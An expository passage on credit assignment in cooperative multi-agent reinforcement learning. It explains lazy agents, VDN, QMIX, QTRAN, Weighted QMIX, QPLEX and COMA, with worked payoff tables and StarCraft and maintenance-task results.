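A central controller can end up with a lazy agent, one that learns to do little because a teammate already earns the reward. Sunehag and colleagues illustrate this with a two-player football team that learns from the number of goals it scores. One player happens to become the better scorer. The other player's shots have worse results on average, so that player learns to stop shooting. Suppose the better player scores with half its shots and the weaker one with a tenth. Each time the weaker player shoots instead of leaving the shot to its teammate, the team loses 0.4 goals on average. But the weaker player needs those shots as practice to become a second scorer.

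More accurate credit wouldn't help the weaker player here. Its shots do lower the score at this stage, so a difference reward with passing as the default would also discourage them. This kind of laziness is partly an exploration problem, because the team has to accept worse results for a while to find out how good the weaker player could become.

Independent learners have a different problem, the spurious rewards described in the first section, which come from a teammate's unseen actions. If a defender is wandering back towards its own goal when its teammate scores at the other end, the defender becomes more likely to wander back in future. Such coincidences may never average out, because the teammate's play keeps changing as it learns.

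Later authors use "lazy" more loosely. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) attributes laziness to agents being unable to work out their own contribution to a shared reward. *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) applies the word to any agent that behaves badly but collects rewards for its teammates' good behaviour, which is closer to the problem of spurious rewards. The difference matters because better credit assignment can remove a spurious reward but may not help the footballer who has stopped shooting.

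### One network per agent, one sum

In VDN, each agent $i$ has its own neural network. The input is $h_i$, the agent's own history of observations and actions. The output is one number $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ for each action the agent could take next. During training, the learning rule adds up the numbers for the actions that the agents actually took:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

This sum is the estimate of the team's action-value. After each step, the learning rule computes the ordinary Q-learning error, with the sum in place of a single agent's estimate:

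$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h'_i, a'_i) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

Here $r$ is the team reward and the primes mark the next step. Backpropagation, the standard way to trace an error back to a network's weights, then sends $\delta$ through the sum into each agent's network. The terms are weighted equally, so every network receives the same error and adjusts its term in the same direction.

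An independent learner fits its own estimate to the whole team reward, while an agent under VDN only has to fit the part that its teammates' terms leave unexplained. For example, the two workers earn 10 if both work, 6 if only the first does, 2 if only the second does and 0 if neither does. Suppose the first worker's term for working has reached 6 and the second's term for resting is 0. If the first works and the second rests, the team earns 6. An independent second worker with an estimate of 0 for resting would raise it toward 6. Under VDN, the two terms already add up to 6, so the error is zero and the second worker's term doesn't change.

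After training, each agent chooses the action that maximises its own term, without information from the others. A sum is largest when each of its terms is largest, so together they choose the joint action that a central controller would pick by maximising $Q_{\text{tot}}$. The next section covers this property, called Individual-Global-Max, and QMIX, which replaces the sum with a more flexible combination. The sum also makes the maximum in the formula for $\delta$ easier to compute. Two agents with eight actions each have 64 joint actions, but VDN only needs to search two lists of eight.

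Sunehag and colleagues motivate the sum with a case in which the team reward has two parts, each depending on one agent's observation and action. The team's value is then exactly the sum of two expected returns. But each return can depend on both agents, because one agent may later block the other's way or take an item first. A term that depends on one agent's history alone can therefore only approximate that return.

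VDN does not require any $Q_i$ to be the value of a particular reward. Each agent's term only has to help the sum predict the team's return. This makes VDN easy to apply, because nobody has to specify individual rewards and, unlike a difference reward, it needs neither a simulator nor an explicit default action. However, an agent's term isn't a reward for that agent's contribution, and working out what it does measure takes further analysis.

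### Switch, Fetch and Checkers

The experiments used two players in small grid mazes. Each player saw a window of five by five squares, reaching four squares ahead and two to either side, so it often had no idea where its teammate was. Each network therefore included a memory, which carried information forward from earlier observations. There were three tasks:

| Task | What the players have to do | Points for the team |
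|---|---|---|
| Switch | Start at opposite ends of the map and reach the other end | 1 for each player that arrives |
| Fetch | Pick up items on the far side and bring them back | 3 for a pick-up, 5 for a drop-off |
| Checkers | Eat apples that lie behind a wall of lemons | 10 per apple and −10 per lemon for one player; 1 and −1 for the other |

In Switch, two players who meet in a narrow corridor can't pass each other, so one of them has to back out. In Fetch, the item becomes available again after each drop-off, and the players do best by taking turns, with one reaching the pick-up point as the other gets back to base.

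In Checkers, the points a player collects don't reflect how much it helps the team. The sensitive player gains ten times as many points from an apple as its teammate does, and loses ten times as many from a lemon. The best plan is therefore for the less sensitive player to eat the lemons that block the way, losing 1 point for each, and leave the apples to its teammate. If the designer rewarded each player only for its own food, the less sensitive player would do better by eating apples and avoiding lemons. The team reward gives it a reason to clear the path, but the benefit comes only later, when its teammate eats the apples.

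Sunehag and colleagues used three maps for Switch, three for Fetch and one for Checkers. They trained each design ten times on each map, with 50,000 episodes per run, and compared the average score over all of training and the score near the end. Besides VDN, they tested independent learners, a central controller that chose among all joint actions, and a hybrid in which a central network received both players' observations but still produced two terms and added them.

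Most of VDN's variants added to the basic design. In several, the agents shared weights, so one network served both players, taking each player's own history as input. Some of these also gave the network role information, a label identifying which player it was controlling. Other variants had connections that passed information between the players' networks.

### Who benefited from sharing a network

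Every version of VDN did much better than the independent learners and the central controller. The hybrid beat the ordinary central controller, which suggests that the sum helped even when the network received all the observations. But it did worse than VDN with separate inputs, so limiting each term to one agent's history seems to have helped as well. The paper presents most of its scores as graphs, so this ranking is clearer than the exact margins. All seven maps had two players, so the experiments didn't test larger teams.

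VDN's summed value did not prevent a lazy agent on the Fetch map with a single corridor when the players had separate networks. An inexperienced second player can easily block the corridor, so its exploration probably reduces the team's reward more there than on an open map, much as in the football example. Sharing weights solved the problem. With one network for both players, whatever one learns about fetching is immediately available to the other, and the two can't behave differently in the same situation. Weight sharing therefore assumes that the players should follow the same policy, which is not part of the team reward.

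The assumption suits Fetch better than the other two tasks. If two identical players meet head-on in a Switch corridor with matching observations and memories, they both push forward or both back out. Role information lets them act differently, and adding it to the version with shared weights improved results on Switch. The version with both also learned the one-corridor Fetch map perfectly. In Checkers, sharing weights caused trouble because the same network had to produce values ten times as large for one player as for the other. Passing information between the players generally made the learning problem more complex, but it helped a lot in Checkers.

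Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) tried to deal with laziness more directly in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*. They estimated whether each agent's observations had a causal relation to the team reward, and penalised agents for which they found none. They report that this improved the performance of teams of independent learners and the abilities of the individual agents. Such a penalty gives an idle agent a reason to act before its actions become useful, which the team reward alone may not do.

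Sunehag and colleagues also plotted the terms of two trained, weight-sharing agents during a game of Fetch, together with the pick-ups and drop-offs. The sum of the terms rose before each rewarding event and fell shortly afterwards. Each agent's term mostly followed the events that agent caused, although the environment had rewarded only the team. This is encouraging, but it comes from one game and one design, and training optimized only the accuracy of the sum, not how it was divided between the agents.

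### What the terms measure

In *Towards Understanding Linear Value Decomposition in Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2020), Wang, Ren and colleagues, who are not the group behind SHAQ, worked out which terms this kind of training produces. Their analysis replaces the neural networks with an idealised learner that works in rounds. In each round, the learner computes a target $y(s,a)$ for every state $s$ and joint action $a$ by adding the reward to the discounted value of the next state, as estimated in the previous round. It then looks for terms whose sum minimises the squared error from these targets, with more weight on joint actions that occur often in the training data.

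The theorem assumes that every agent can tell which state it is in, that the data include every joint action, and that the agents chose their actions independently of each other when they collected the data. With $n$ agents, the best-fitting terms are then

$$Q_i(s,a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\big[y(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big] - \frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[y(s,a)\big] + w_i(s), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(s) = 0$$

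The first term is the average target when agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ and its teammates behave as they do in the data. The formula then subtracts $(n-1)/n$ times the average target over all joint actions. The last term, $w_i(s)$, can be any number, as long as these terms sum to zero across the agents.

For the two workers there is only one round and one state, so the targets are simply the team rewards. Suppose each worked half the time in the data, independently of the other. The overall average is 4.5, and half of that is 2.25. With every $w_i$ set to zero, the terms are:

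| | Average team reward | Term |
|---|---|---|
| First works | 8 | 5.75 |
| First rests | 1 | −1.25 |
| Second works | 6 | 3.75 |
| Second rests | 3 | 0.75 |

When both work, the terms add up to 9.5, although the team earns 10. The other sums are 6.5 instead of 6, 2.5 instead of 2, and −0.5 instead of 0. No sum of separate terms can express the 2 points that the team earns only when both work, so the fit spreads the error evenly, leaving each of the four cells off by half a point. The terms also aren't wages, since the first worker's value for resting is −1.25 even though the team never earns less than 0.

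Adding 100 to both of the first worker's terms and subtracting 100 from both of the second's leaves every sum unchanged, so the fit is equally good and no amount of data can distinguish the two versions. This reward ambiguity is limited to one constant for the two workers, or $n-1$ constants per state for a team of $n$. The data fix everything else about the terms. The constant doesn't affect behaviour, because the first worker compares 105.75 with 98.75 instead of 5.75 with −1.25, and working is better by 7 in both cases.

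These constants are a narrower case of the free term from the first section. They don't depend on any agent's action, and they must sum to zero across the agents.

When the constants are zero, the fraction $(n-1)/n$ makes each agent's term, averaged over the data, exactly $1/n$ of the team's average, or 2.25 for each worker. Each term still rises or falls with the agent's own choice. If every joint action earned the same reward, each agent would get an equal share of it, while the counterfactual credit covered in a later section would give everyone zero. Wang and colleagues point out that Q-learning needs the equal share because the terms have to add up to a correct estimate of the team's value. But any other division of the average, with the constants adjusted to match, would meet that need just as well.

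The data do determine how much better one of an agent's actions is than another. For the two workers, the gaps between working and resting are 7 and 3, which are also their Shapley values. They match because, with two agents, averaging over a teammate who works half the time is the same as averaging over who joins first. In larger teams the two averages generally differ. When each teammate independently works half the time, every group of the other agents gets equal weight, while the Shapley value gives equal weight to every joining order.

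### Why the Fetch terms made sense

If the constants can take any value in each state, they can also change from one moment to the next. In a game that both agents observe completely, the first agent's term could rise before every pick-up by the second, as long as the second agent's term fell by the same amount. The sum and both agents' choices would still be right. The requirement that the terms add up to the team's value therefore can't be what produces a sensible-looking division like the one in the Fetch plot.

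It more likely comes from how little each agent could see. An agent's term can only anticipate events that its own history gives some sign of. If a player can't see its teammate approaching the pick-up point, its term has no way of rising at the right time, and the teammate's term has to account for the reward. Sharing weights reduces the freedom further. Adding a constant to the shared network raises both players' terms, so the constants can't cancel unless the network can tell from the players' histories which one it is serving. (The theorem itself doesn't cover Fetch, because its players can't identify the full state.)

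The same reasoning suggests that VDN could credit an agent for a reward it did nothing to bring about. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (Sunehag, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2023) describes VDN as giving an agent credit according to how well its state and action predict the team's return. If a player in Fetch regularly sees its teammate carry an item past it just before a drop-off, the sight predicts 5 points, and the player's own term may take part of the credit. The player will still choose correctly as long as its term rises by the same amount for all of its actions, but anyone using the terms to judge who contributed what would be misled.

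The 2023 paper also applies the idea to a case without this ambiguity, in which a single agent has several policies and only one of them acts in any episode. Because the policy responsible for the return is known, the learning rule trains that policy's value towards the whole return and the combined value of the others towards zero. When all the members of a team act at once, there is no record of which member was responsible.

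### Credit depends on the data

Wang and colleagues show that VDN has an implicit default action. In their theorem, VDN's terms compare each action with the average over what the agents did in the data, which makes them a kind of difference reward with past behaviour as the default. They most resemble the aristocrat utility from the previous section, which subtracts the average over an agent's own possible actions. VDN's terms also average over the teammates' actions, since each term depends only on its own agent.

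A different set of data therefore gives different credit, even if the task and the rewards stay the same. The first worker adds 8 points if the second is working and 6 if it is resting. The second adds 4 or 2. The gaps between the terms are averages of these numbers, weighted by how often the teammate worked:

| How often each worked in the data | First worker's gain from working | Second worker's gain from working |
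|---|---|---|
| One time in ten | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Half the time | 7 | 3 |
| Nine times in ten | 7.8 | 3.8 |

As both workers come to work nearly all the time, the gains approach 8 and 4, which are the workers' difference rewards when both work. The fit also becomes more accurate for the cases that appear most often in the data. When each works nine times in ten, the terms for working add up to 9.98, close to the true 10, but the estimate for the rare case in which both rest is off by 1.62.

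The changing credit does no harm here because both workers should work in any case, but it can do harm when an agent's best action depends on what its teammate does. The two redundant workers with a fuel cost from the previous section earn 5 points if one works, 4 if both do and 0 if neither does. Working therefore adds 5 points if the other worker rests and subtracts 1 if the other works. With uniform data, the average gain from working is 2 for each, so both choose to work. If the next round uses fresh data in which each worker follows that choice 95% of the time, the gain becomes $0.05 \times 5 - 0.95 \times 1 = -0.7$, so both choose to rest. In the following round, both mostly rest, so the gain is 4.7 and both go back to work. The pair alternates between 4 points and 0 and never settles on the 5 points that one worker alone would bring.

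A practical version of VDN would swing less sharply, because it corrects its terms in small steps and reuses stored experience from many earlier episodes. Wang and colleagues assume a single best joint policy in their stability results, so those results don't cover the fuel example, which has two, one for each worker that could stay at home.

The formula also depends on the assumptions about the data. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues show that if agents can't identify the state, or if they coordinated their actions while collecting the data, finding the terms is as hard as solving a broad class of least-squares problems that have no known general formula. Training still produces terms in those cases, but there is probably no simple description of what they measure.

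### Estimates that grow without limit

In tasks with many steps, the terms from one round go into the targets for the next, so fitting errors can compound. Wang and colleagues give an example with two agents, two actions and two states. In the good state, the team earns 1 point whenever both agents choose action 1 and nothing otherwise. If both choose action 2, they move to a second state, where they earn nothing and can't leave. Any other joint action keeps them in the good state. The best policy is for both agents to always choose action 1, which is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 if the discount factor is 0.99.

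Let $V$ be the current estimate of what the good state is worth, and suppose that the estimate for the dead end has already shrunk to zero. The targets in the good state are:

| | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: action 1 | $1+\gamma V$ | $\gamma V$ |
| Agent 1: action 2 | $\gamma V$ | 0 |

Once $V$ is large, three of these numbers are large and nearly equal, while the fourth is zero. A sum of separate terms can't reproduce that pattern. With uniform data, the best fit puts two of the large entries too low and the zero too high. It also puts the top-left entry too high, and that is the entry which determines the good state's value in the next round. The formula gives

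$$V_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{5}{4}\gamma V$$

If $\gamma$ is above 4/5, each round multiplies the old estimate by more than 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a starting estimate of zero, $V$ passes the true value of 100 in the 17th round and then keeps growing by about a quarter per round. Wang and colleagues prove that the estimates diverge from every starting point when $\gamma$ is between 4/5 and 1, which includes the values most people use. They also trained a VDN on this task, and its estimates diverged too. In the idealised version, both agents eventually prefer action 1 and keep preferring it while their estimates grow, so you couldn't detect the problem just by checking that they behave well.

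The remedy is to learn from data that resemble the agents' current behaviour. Suppose each agent picks the action with its highest term, except that with a small probability $\epsilon$ it picks an action at random. Both agents then choose action 2 so rarely that this case hardly affects the fit. In this example, the same calculation settles at about 133 for $\epsilon = 0.1$ and at 100.2 for $\epsilon = 0.01$. Wang and colleagues found that training was stable at both settings. They also prove that if $\epsilon$ is small enough and there is a single best joint policy, at least one set of values leads the agents to act optimally and stays the same in further rounds. The proof does not guarantee that learning will reach those values from every starting point.

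A system that learns only from a fixed set of old records can't use this remedy. In a later version of the paper, Wang and colleagues tested such learning on nine maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, modified so that every agent observed the full state. They first trained VDN in the usual way and kept all of its experience, from the earliest random play onwards. They then trained new agents on these records alone. New VDN agents did poorly, even with records from VDN's own training. QTRAN and QPLEX, which combine the agents' terms more flexibly than a sum does, learned far more from the same data.

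## Small games in which dividing the value goes wrong

In the two-worker table, VDN's best-fitting sum was off by half a point in every cell, but both agents still chose to work. In other small tables, the same kind of error changes what the agents do. Researchers have designed several methods around a few of these tables, which readers can check by hand.

### An undervalued branch

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, gave two agents a game with two steps. In the first step only the first agent's choice matters. If it picks A, the team earns 7 in the second step whatever the agents do. If it picks B, the second step pays:

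| | Second agent: A | Second agent: B |
|---|---|---|
| First agent: A | 0 | 1 |
| First agent: B | 1 | 8 |

The best plan is to enter this branch and then both choose B, for 8 points.

Suppose the agents have tried all four cells equally often. For either agent, A has averaged 0.5 and B has averaged 4.5, and the overall average is 2.5. By VDN's closed form from the previous section, the best-fitting sum for a cell is the two agents' averages minus the overall average:

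$$0.5+0.5-2.5=-1.5,\qquad 0.5+4.5-2.5=2.5,\qquad 4.5+4.5-2.5=6.5$$

The fitted values are therefore −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5. The right cell still has the highest value, so the agents would play well if they reached this branch. But the branch seems to be worth only 6.5 and the other is worth 7, so the first agent chooses the other branch. Dividing the value badly in the second step has led to the wrong credit for an action in the first step.

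Rashid and colleagues trained a VDN for 5,000 episodes, and it learned values of −1.87, 2.31, 2.33 and 6.51 for the four cells. In the first step it valued A at 6.94 and B at about 6.35. These are slightly lower than the second-step values because the discount factor was 0.99. Independent learners undervalued B even more. They learned only the averages, so the first agent valued B at 4.47 in the first step.

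Rashid and colleagues had the agents play at random throughout, to isolate what each method could represent. The failure depends on this random play. If each agent picked B in the second branch more than about 59% of the time, the best-fitting sum for two Bs would rise above 7. Since both agents' terms are already higher for B there, VDN would probably find the right plan if its agents explored less over time.

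### Mixing instead of adding

QMIX, the method that Rashid and colleagues proposed, keeps one network per agent but replaces the sum with a second network, called the mixing network. It takes the agents' terms as inputs and outputs the team value, $Q_{\text{tot}}$. None of its weights can be negative, which ensures that

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

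The team value never falls when an agent's term rises. Separate networks, called hypernetworks, set the mixing network's non-negative weights from the global state, which is available only during training. This avoids the restriction that non-negative weights would place on how the team value depends on the state if the state were an ordinary input alongside the terms. After training, the agents no longer need the mixing network, and each chooses its action as in VDN.

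Unlike a plain sum, QMIX's mixing network can be nonlinear, so it can represent the payoffs in the second branch. For example, let each agent's term in that branch be 0 for A and 1 for B, and call their total $x$. The function $x + 6\max(0, x-1)$ never falls as $x$ rises, and it turns totals of 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 1 and 8. After training, QMIX valued the four cells at 0.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 8.00 and the first agent's options at 6.93 and 7.92, and it took the better branch. A version that ignored the global state did equally well. Two versions without the nonlinearity, one using a weighted sum and the other adding a state-dependent number to a plain sum, still valued the pair of Bs at about 6.5.

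QMIX can also fit the two-worker table exactly. If the workers' terms are 6 and 2 for working and 0 for resting, and $x$ is the sum of their terms, then $x+\max(0,x-6)$ gives the table's four values, 0, 2, 6 and 10.

However, the terms now give less information about credit. In VDN, the data determined the gap between an agent's terms for working and resting. In QMIX, that gap can have any size, because multiplying the first worker's terms by 100 and dividing the mixing network's weights on them by 100 leaves $Q_{\text{tot}}$ unchanged. We can interpret only how the terms rank an agent's actions, so QMIX reduces the error in the team value but increases the reward ambiguity.

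### The condition that both methods satisfy

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, gave a name to the property that lets agents act separately after training. Individual-Global-Max, or IGM, holds if each agent's own best action is its part of the team's best joint action:

$$\arg\max_{a} Q_{\text{tot}}(h,a) = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1,a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n,a_n)\Big)$$

Here $h$ is the joint history of all agents. Monotonic mixing, as in QMIX, is sufficient for IGM. If every agent's term is at its maximum, changing actions can't raise any term, so it can't raise the team value. The same holds for VDN's sum, which is a special case of monotonic mixing.

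Monotonic mixing isn't necessary for IGM, as a game from the same paper shows:

| | Second agent: 1 | Second agent: 2 | Second agent: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: 1 | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| First agent: 2 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| First agent: 3 | −12 | 0 | 0 |

If each agent's term is 1 for action 1 and 0 for the others, both agents choose action 1 and earn the 8, so IGM holds. But no monotonic function can reproduce the table, whatever the terms. The first agent does better with action 1 than with action 2 when the second plays action 1, but better with action 2 when the second plays action 2. A monotonic function can't reverse the order of the first agent's actions when the second agent's action changes.

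### Credit that depends on the teammate

With uniform data, action 1 averages $(8-12-12)/3 = -5.33$ and each of the other actions averages $(-12+0+0)/3 = -4$. Independent learners therefore avoid the only action that can lead to 8, as they did in Claus and Boutilier's game with a large penalty. Modelling the team's value as a sum of per-agent terms doesn't help, because in the best-fitting sum the team's best joint action has the lowest value in the table, at −6.22, compared with −4.89 when only one agent picks action 1 and −3.56 when neither does.

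As in the two-worker example, the averages depend on the teammate's behaviour. If the teammate plays action 1 with probability $p$ and one of the other two actions otherwise, action 1 is worth $20p-12$ on average and either alternative is worth $-12p$. Action 1 is better only if $p$ is above 3/8, and random play gives $p = 1/3$, which is slightly too low.

| How often the teammate plays action 1 | Average for action 1 | Average for action 2 or 3 |
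|---|---|---|
| One time in twenty | −11 | −0.6 |
| One time in three | −5.33 | −4 |
| Nine times in ten | 6 | −10.8 |

All of these numbers are correct. An agent whose teammate nearly always chooses the safe action would lose about 10 points by switching to action 1. The credit measures an action's effect given the team's current behavior, not what the agents could achieve if both changed their actions at once.

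Son and colleagues report that neither VDN nor QMIX found the best pair of actions in this game. They and two later groups tried to remove the restriction while still letting each agent choose its actions independently.

### QTRAN: matching the value only where it matters

QTRAN learns an unrestricted estimate of the team's value, $Q_{\text{jt}}$, alongside a sum of individual terms. The sum doesn't have to match that estimate everywhere. If the agents can identify the state, the conditions are

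$$\sum_i Q_i(a_i) - Q_{\text{jt}}(a) \;\begin{cases} = 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is the joint action the terms select}\\ \ge 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Otherwise, a third network adds a correction that doesn't depend on the actions.

In the three-action game, terms of 4 for action 1 and 0 for the other actions meet these conditions. Their sum is exactly right, at 8, when both agents play action 1, the best pair. When only one agent plays action 1, the sum is 4, which is 16 too high but harmless. Terms that favour action 2 can't meet the conditions, because they would have to sum to 0 when both agents play action 2 and to at least 8 when both play action 1. That is impossible if each agent's term is higher for action 2 than for action 1.

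Checking every joint action would take too much computation in a large team, so QTRAN penalises violations in the data it samples. This encourages the conditions to hold but doesn't guarantee them. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found this approximation hard to optimise and report poor results for QTRAN in simulated StarCraft battles. In Son and colleagues' own tests, however, QTRAN solved the three-action game and beat VDN and QMIX in a predator-prey game and a resource-allocation task, by wider margins when failures to cooperate were punished more heavily. Amato cautions that Son and colleagues prove that QTRAN satisfies IGM, but not that it can represent every value function for which IGM is possible.

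### Weighted QMIX: changing which errors count

Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) observe in *Weighted QMIX* that QMIX doesn't need a richer set of functions to select good joint actions. If the agents observe the full state, a monotonic function can always give the best joint action the highest value, as the terms of 1 and 0 did above. But training fits the function to all the joint actions in the data, and reducing the errors on many poor ones can lower the total error more than estimating the best one accurately.

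Their example is the three-action game, but its numbers don't quite support the point. They give the best monotonic fit as −12 throughout the first row and column and 0 elsewhere. That fit is 20 below the true payoff of 8 for the best pair of actions, a squared error of 400. A fit with 8 for that pair and −6 everywhere else is also monotonic, and its squared error is only 288. The best monotonic fit with equal weights would therefore lead to the right actions here. QMIX probably failed in Son and colleagues' experiment because gradient descent adjusts the terms gradually and can settle on a worse fit.

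The argument works in a slightly harsher game, where a half-match has a payoff of −20 instead of −12. The best monotonic fit then puts −14.4 in the first row and column and 0 elsewhere, with an error of 627. The best monotonic fit that ranks the best joint action highest has an error of 800. If errors on every other joint action are given half weight, any fit of the first kind has an error of at least 523, while the fit that ranks the best joint action highest has an error of only 400.

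Rashid and colleagues prove that if every joint action except the best one gets a small enough weight, the fit always ranks the best one highest. This version requires knowing the best joint action in advance, so they use an approximation in practice. They also propose an optimistic version, which gives full weight to any joint action whose value the current fit underestimates and a smaller weight to the rest. Both versions need a second, unrestricted network to estimate the value of the joint action selected using QMIX's terms. The learning targets use this estimate.

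Older methods for independent learners used similar optimism. Lauer and Riedmiller showed in 2000 that agents which ignore every result that would lower an estimate find the best joint action if the environment is deterministic and only one joint action is best. Optimism is riskier when rewards are random. For example, if an action gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability, and the optimistic version weights overestimates at one tenth of the normal amount, the action's fitted value settles at about 9.1, although its average reward is 5.

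In one experiment, eight agents hunted prey and lost 2 points whenever one of them attempted a capture alone. Plain QMIX never learned to earn a positive reward, while both weighted versions solved the task, and did so faster than QTRAN. The weighted versions also performed better under long periods of random exploration on several StarCraft maps. On the corridor map, they did worse than QMIX until Rashid and colleagues changed the design of the second network, so the added components can also hurt performance.

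### QPLEX: weights that depend on the joint action

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, took a third route. They split each agent's term into the value of its best action, $V_i$, and an advantage, $A_i$, which is zero for the best action and zero or negative for the others. The team's value is then

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(a) = \sum_i V_i + \sum_i \lambda_i(a)\,A_i(a_i), \qquad \lambda_i(a) > 0$$

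The second sum is zero when every agent takes its best action and zero or negative otherwise, so IGM holds for any positive weights. The weights $\lambda_i$ can depend on all the agents' actions, which QMIX doesn't allow. In the full method, they also depend on the agents' histories.

In the three-action game, let the $V_i$ add up to 8 and let actions 2 and 3 each have an advantage of −1. If only one agent deviates from action 1, its advantage needs a weight of 20, since $8-20=-12$. If both deviate, a weight of 4 on each gives $8-4-4=0$. These weights fit the payoff table exactly, but an agent's deviation lowers the total by 20 or by 4 depending on its teammate's action, while its own advantage is −1 in both cases.

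Wang and colleagues prove that, with sufficiently flexible networks, QPLEX can represent every value function compatible with IGM. They report that it learned the best policy in their small test games, including a harder version of the three-action game in which two of the safe pairs give a reward of 6 instead of 0. They also report that it beat other Q-learning methods in StarCraft. But QPLEX failed the predator-prey task in the Weighted QMIX experiments, even though it could represent the right values. A network that can fit the whole table still has to learn from data in which the good joint action may be rare.

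More recent work puts less emphasis on building IGM into the network. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) drops the monotonic restriction. It finds that if the agents nearly always take their preferred actions, training moves away from solutions that violate IGM and settles on ones that satisfy it. The proof covers only a single state, but the unrestricted method also outperformed monotonic ones in StarCraft and simulated football. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that monotonic methods sometimes find the best joint action in payoff tables they can't represent, and struggle mainly when the ranking of an agent's actions changes greatly with its teammate's choice.

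### Redundant components

These games were designed to make dividing the value fail, so they don't show how often it fails in practice. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) measures such failures in a simulated maintenance task small enough to compute a nearly optimal plan for.

They start from a two-agent repair game. Two components have failed, and each agent can repair its own or do nothing. Suppose the repairs cost 1 and 2, and a failure of the whole system costs 20:

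| | Neither repairs | Only the first | Only the second | Both repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working component is enough | −20 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Both components must work | −20 | −21 | −22 | −3 |

With uniform data, repairing beats doing nothing by an average of 9 points for the first agent and 8 for the second. These gaps are the same in both systems, so both agents maximize their VDN terms by repairing in either case. This is right when both components must work but wasteful when one is enough. The redundant system has the same problem as the two workers who both burn fuel although either could do the job alone.

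Bhustali and colleagues also claim that QMIX can't represent the best joint action in the redundant system, but they prove only that it can't reproduce all four payoffs. Values of −1 if only the first agent repairs, −3 if both do and −11 if the first doesn't are monotonic and rank the best joint action highest. This fit has a large squared error under uniform data, though, and the monotonic fit with the smallest error again has both agents repairing.

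The main experiment has four components that deteriorate at random, each managed by its own agent. An agent can inspect its component, repair it or do nothing, and the system keeps working as long as enough components do. Bhustali and colleagues varied that number from one to four. The table gives the expected discounted cost of each method's best result from ten training runs, so lower is better:

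| Method | One of four needed | Two of four | Three of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly optimal central plan | 50.41 | 138.59 | 303.93 | 747.54 |
| Central Q-learner choosing joint actions | 50.81 | 141.70 | 312.61 | 750.20 |
| Shared information, separate choices (DCMAC) | 53.83 | 144.45 | 311.37 | 749.57 |
| Separate policies, central value estimate (IACC-PS) | 53.58 | 146.39 | 310.48 | 748.78 |
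| QMIX | 56.71 | 144.31 | 309.16 | 747.53 |
| VDN | 58.18 | 148.93 | 309.25 | 746.64 |
| Best simple maintenance rule | 70.19 | 159.32 | 358.51 | 913.03 |

When all four components had to work, QMIX and VDN matched the central plan to within sampling error. When one was enough, QMIX's cost was 12.5% higher than the plan's, and VDN's was 15.4% higher. The average gap across all methods in which agents choose separately, including some not listed here, grew from 0.3% to 10.3%. The same trend appeared with two or three components and with a smaller penalty for failure.

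Dividing the value can't explain the whole gap. DCMAC sees the condition of every component and doesn't split the team's value into terms, yet it cost 6.8% more than the plan in the most redundant system. It chooses each agent's action separately, which makes it hard to coordinate who should repair. The ranking also depends on the amount of redundancy. When two components were needed, QMIX had the lowest cost of the methods that choose actions separately. Some methods spent too much on repairs, as the two-agent game might suggest, but others timed their inspections badly or accepted too much risk of failure.

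Results also varied between runs, which the best runs alone don't show. QMIX's ten runs in the most redundant system had costs from 56.71 to 64.08, the highest being 27% above the central plan's. All ten still cost less than the best simple maintenance rule.

Bhustali and colleagues also trained the methods on the Climb Game, a variant of Claus and Boutilier's penalty game with a best reward of 11 and penalties of −30. VDN earned at most 6 per round, and QMIX reached 11 in only a few of its 30 runs. In its best run, QMIX assigned a value of −9.54 to each of the five joint actions involving action 2. This was close to their true average of −9.4, but their rewards ranged from −30 to 7. The agents' individual values for action 2 were about −5,154 and −5,412, far below any reward in the game.

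## StarCraft battles: counterfactual credit against an undivided reward

The games in the previous section are small enough to check by hand. To test the same methods on a larger scale, many researchers use only short battles from StarCraft, a commercial strategy game in which players build armies and fight each other. On one side, a separate agent controls each unit and sees only what is near that unit. The game's scripted AI controls the other side. The team of agents receives one reward, based mainly on the damage it does, the enemies it kills and whether it wins.

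### Comparing an action with its alternatives

In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) set up battles between equal teams of three marines, five marines, five wraiths (aircraft), or two dragoons with three zealots. Each agent could see only as far as a ranged unit can shoot, which made the task much harder. A team following a hand-written rule to run forward and concentrate fire on one enemy at a time won 98% of the five-marine battles with a full view, but only 66% with the limited one. The team's reward was the damage it inflicted minus half the damage it took, plus 10 for each kill. A win added 200 plus the team's remaining health.

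Difference rewards would require replaying each moment without one agent's action, and StarCraft can't be reset to an arbitrary moment. The method in the 2017 paper, called COMA, uses a learned estimate instead. Each agent has a policy network, the actor, which gives every available action a probability. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect. Training makes an action more likely if it did better than some baseline and less likely if it did worse. Only the actors are needed after training, so the critic can be central. COMA's critic takes in the full state and everyone's actions, and it estimates the team's action-value $Q(s,a)$. Agent $i$'s advantage is then

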